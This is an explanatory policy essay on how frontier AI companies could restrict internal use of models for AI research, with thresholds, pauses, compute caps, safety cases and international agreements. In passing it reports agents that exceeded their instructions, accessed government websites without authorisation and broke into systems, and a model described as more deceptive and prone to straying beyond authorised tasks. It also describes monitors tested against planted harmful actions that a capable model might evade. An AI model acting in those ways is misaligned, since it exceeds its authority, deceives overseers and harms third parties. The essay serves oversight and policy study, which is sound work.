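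A limit on users needs a limit on agents as well. A company could cut its users from 3,000 to 30 and lose hardly any research speed if those 30 people run 10,000 agents. The cut would also concentrate the model's power in a smaller group, which would make the insider problem worse.

A ban on using the model for AI R&D directly targets the acceleration of AI research, but it is hard to define which uses count. An engineer who has the model repair a data pipeline may be helping to train the next model without thinking of it as AI research. A company can also train a new model on text that the restricted one has written, so the ban has to cover use of the model's output as well as use of the model itself.

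Anthropic adopted a temporary version of this ban on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security teams can still use it, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports.

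The wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would take a little over nine days with the new one, so the company loses less than five days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose 20 to 30 days.

The effect would be larger under rapid recursive self-improvement, because each model would have to wait before it could work on the next. A 14-day rule would allow at most 26 such steps a year, and a 90-day rule at most four. But the proposed law would apply only to a "significantly more capable" model, so a company could avoid it by making a series of small upgrades. To prevent this, the law could set the last model that went through a full wait as the baseline for judging every new model.

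A cap on compute limits research whether or not a company admits that the work is AI R&D. If AI has made researchers 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated for Anthropic, the company would have to cut its research compute to about a third of its current level to return to its old pace. This figure comes from Greenblatt's rough formula, in which labour counts slightly more than compute. A smaller cut might be enough, because it would also leave less compute for the agents that supply the extra labour.

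Even under a complete ban on internal use, staff can use the model as customers if the company has released it to the public, or use a competitor's model if one of similar ability has been released. The ban therefore slows research only while the model is clearly better than anything on sale. It also still allows tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### What has triggered restrictions so far

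OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own models in the second half of 2026. None of the triggers was a score on AI research tasks.

| Date | What the company stopped or delayed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The break-in, and early evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
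| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in alignment tests |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: full internal deployment of a frontier model | Monitoring and controls that it wanted to strengthen first |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | No incident; the company wanted time to improve safeguards |

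The August pause was the closest to a tripwire, because part of the trigger was a capability threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. On August 7 the company decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and then required monitoring for all use of the model with tools. OpenAI also wrote that rapid progress in its internal research added urgency, but it gave no figure for this progress and no level at which it would have acted.

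The September pause followed several disclosures of agents exceeding their instructions. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that some agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI says the pause ended on October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

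OpenAI had to weigh GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that it was also more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release protects customers but does not by itself stop staff from using the model.

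OpenAI reviews every model before it moves from research to staff use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. This makes the review the obvious place for a test of research ability. OpenAI could keep the review as it is and add a rule that a model above a set score stays in research until the company has met stated conditions.

Of these measures, Anthropic's 14-day wait is the most clearly about AI research. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. However, the wait doesn't depend on a model's research score, since any model that advances the frontier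 triggers it.

These cases show that a leading company will sometimes stop valuable work for safety. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop because a benchmark score crossed a preset threshold. In most of them, leaders decided that the situation was serious enough only after it arose, and they also decided when it was over.

### Moving resources instead of stopping work

A restriction can also redirect a company's people and computers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes an if-then version of "pacing". Careful analysis would first establish which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and at what threshold. If companies exceeded the threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from that research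 to spreading existing AI through the economy and to research that makes further automation safer. The safety research could improve the models themselves or help society withstand them, for example through better cybersecurity.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them for AI R&D. After crossing the threshold, it moves 20,000 of these to serving customers and 10,000 to safety research. This halves its R&D compute, which by Greenblatt's formula would slow progress by about 27% if research labour stayed the same. But all of its chips are still in use, and the 20,000 serving customers now earn money. The company therefore has less reason to resist the restriction than if it had to leave the chips idle.

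Fist and colleagues want any intervention to meet five criteria. It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or useful even if the risks turn out to be small. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. A ban on using models for AI R&D meets these criteria better than a halt to training, since customers can keep getting improved products. But if only one company adopts the ban, it puts that company at a disadvantage and so fails the fourth criterion.

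The proposal does not set a threshold, which is the hardest number to choose. Fist and colleagues ask which activities should count and how long policymakers would have to act if progress is exponential. They also recommend that companies publish detailed figures on research automation, such as the gap between internal and public models, but they oppose requiring this by law. A government might then have to apply a threshold using only the figures that companies chose to share. Moving compute to customers could also speed up research later, because the revenue would pay for more chips.

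### The costs, and the replies

The objection that companies take most seriously is the loss of safety research, because a frontier model is both the best subject for such research and a very good researcher. In a project that Fist and colleagues describe, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for 5 to 7 days and improved performance by 97%. Two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show what can go wrong, while current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

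The usual reply is to exempt safety research, and both companies have done so. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first, while much other work on Astra stayed paused. During its delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the work of finding them. But a model that proposes and tests hypotheses for a safety team uses the same skills that a tripwire on AI research measures. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product. The exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered named projects with their own compute budget and an outside evaluator could read a sample of the logs.

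Another objection is that rivals will keep using their own models without restriction. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead in half, and at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival's time horizon would grow by about 30% during the delay.

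In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that a company can lead by example. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such refusals, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice. It is less convincing for a long ban on using the best model, because a rival that adopted the ban would give up research speed as well as money. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei also suggested that Anthropic wouldn't stand alone and let competitors pass it. Short restrictions are therefore realistic for one company acting alone, but long ones probably need an agreement or a law.

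False alarms are less damaging if the response is graded. A company could add monitoring and run fewer agents while a fuller assessment checks the first score, instead of immediately banning use of the model for AI R&D. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does something similar for single runs. A rule that halted training after one automatic test would make every error very damaging.

Delay can also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Fist and colleagues list faster economic growth and new medicines among the benefits that slower AI progress could postpone. A restriction on internal research would leave existing models available to hospitals and laboratories, and redirected chips could make them cheaper, but it would delay any benefits from the next model. Amodei accepts the delay because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical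 capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies spend the time on alignment. Fist and colleagues add that waiting until something goes badly wrong could lead to a cruder response, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would block beneficial uses along with risky ones.

The best objection to voluntary restrictions is that a company can rewrite them. Amodei calls Anthropic's new steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares while Amodei called for restraint. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that bank supervisors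 are effective only because serious government penalties back them up, but embedded evaluators have no such backing.

Amodei agrees that companies need legal limits. In June he called for mandatory testing that would cover automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases. Until such a law exists, a company's promise to restrict a model depends on its leaders' willingness to keep it, though a public score and a published rule at least let everyone see when they break it.

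### Keeping the strongest models inside

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that some staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be almost the opposite of restricting internal use once a threshold is crossed. According to the article, many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

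Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse by outsiders. Criminals couldn't ask it for help with an attack, and the company would have far fewer users to watch. But the model could still be stolen, act without authorisation, or speed up research beyond what people can oversee. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

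Keeping a model internal could accelerate AI research more than releasing it would. A company that doesn't serve a model to customers has more computers free to run it for research, and competitors and the public can't see what the model can do. A policy that responds to danger only by cancelling releases would therefore limit the strongest models to internal use, which is the use that a threshold on AI research ability is supposed to restrict. A company that withholds a model from the public should at least make a separate decision about staff use.

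### Agreements between competitors

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask companies to slow down immediately. Fist and colleagues find three claims behind it: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the ability to slow down is a good response. They think the first claim has some empirical support, but note that the statement gives no specific justification for any of the three.

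In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei writes that the agreement between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, even for a good reason. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

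Amodei insists that pacing AI development is not a halt, and he still considers stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. In November he described two ways the government could slow it down: limit the computing power that companies use for AI R&D, or block the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards match their capabilities. CyberScoop reports that he prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggested that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

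A block on internal use probably gives companies more reason to improve their safeguards than a cap on compute does. A company under a block can resume use as soon as it shows that its safeguards work, while a cap limits a company with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one. But somebody has to judge the safeguards, which is harder than counting chips, and a government under pressure from industry could accept a weak case. A cap would be the better choice if nobody knew how to tell whether safeguards were adequate.

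On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that these limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure. Their proposal has a similar structure to Amodei's blocks, so the two companies disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have thresholds. Neither proposal uses a public benchmark of research ability.

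The only agreement that companies have signed is much weaker. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

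Audits could still support a tripwire, since an auditor can check whether a company followed its own rule. They can't help if the company has no rule about research ability, or if it changes the rule shortly before the audit.

Bills before Congress are more specific about internal models. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require companies to explain how they review risks before internal deployment and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report on an internal model that has, without prompting, shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a legal threshold for AI R&D, but crossing it would trigger a report, not a restriction. The words "without prompting" also exclude a model that greatly speeds up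 research because its developers asked it to.

### Agreement between countries

Even a binding American law would leave companies elsewhere free to continue. Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic believes the leading companies would have to take part and have a credible way to show they were complying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* supports the warning but argues that Anthropic understated the extraordinary barriers to controlling the technology.

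Verification is one of those barriers. An inspector can count missiles and watch a country destroy them, but a data centre can switch quickly from serving customers to running AI research. Fist and colleagues therefore want government and industry to develop verification technology before anyone has agreed on what to verify. Their plans include test sites for monitoring hardware, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. They also want intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring computing power without the other country's cooperation.

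Politics is the other barrier. Three days after the White House accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei, by contrast, praises the White House for steps towards an incident hotline with China. Fist and colleagues recommend using the two countries' existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth. Such guidelines could include common tests and a common threshold long before either country was ready to promise a restriction. If a crisis then made both willing to slow down, they would not have to agree on a measurement first.

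### Lifting a restriction

A model that scored 74% against a limit of 70% will not score lower in six months, and will probably score higher because its tools will have improved. A company therefore can't wait for the score to fall before lifting the restriction. It can lift the restriction if better tests show that the original score overstated the model's ability, or if the company's safeguards have become strong enough for a model of that ability.

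The conditions companies have announced so far are vague. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Anthropic will extend the delay of its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Neither company gives a measure that would let an outsider predict or dispute the decision. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a clear end date, but that date doesn't depend on what happens in the meantime. A time limit is easy to verify and keeps a restriction from continuing indefinitely through neglect, so it makes sense as a minimum, but it should extend automatically if tests during the wait find a serious problem.

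A better approach could be to require structured safety documentation before returning a model to staff. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, OpenAI says it believes companies should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Its goal is a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI concedes that this argument is hard to make as rigorous for an AI model as for an aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For internal use, the company would have to document who gets access, how many agents they may run and what evidence shows that it would notice a problem.

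Some of that evidence can be numerical. Testers can plant harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all 300 planted actions, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such actions. To show a miss rate below 0.1% at the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch all of about 3,000. The result applies only to actions like the planted ones, and a capable model may find ways to misbehave that the testers didn't think of. The company would also need evidence about the oversight gap, for example that reviewers aren't missing more defects as the amount of AI-written code grows.

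A company can restore access in stages, as OpenAI did in August when it cleared its research workloads one at a time. Safety teams would regain access first, then a few research teams with limited numbers of agents, and then everyone else. The company would withdraw access again if monitoring found serious violations. It should also set the next threshold before it lifts the restriction. Otherwise the next model's score will have no consequences, because it will already be above the only threshold.

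The decision to lift a restriction shouldn't rest only with the people who need the model to meet a deadline. Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time to align and safeguard their models. The same evaluators could confirm that a company has met its conditions for lifting a restriction. If they disagree with the company, the model should stay restricted while a government office or a second team of evaluators examines the evidence and decides by a fixed date.
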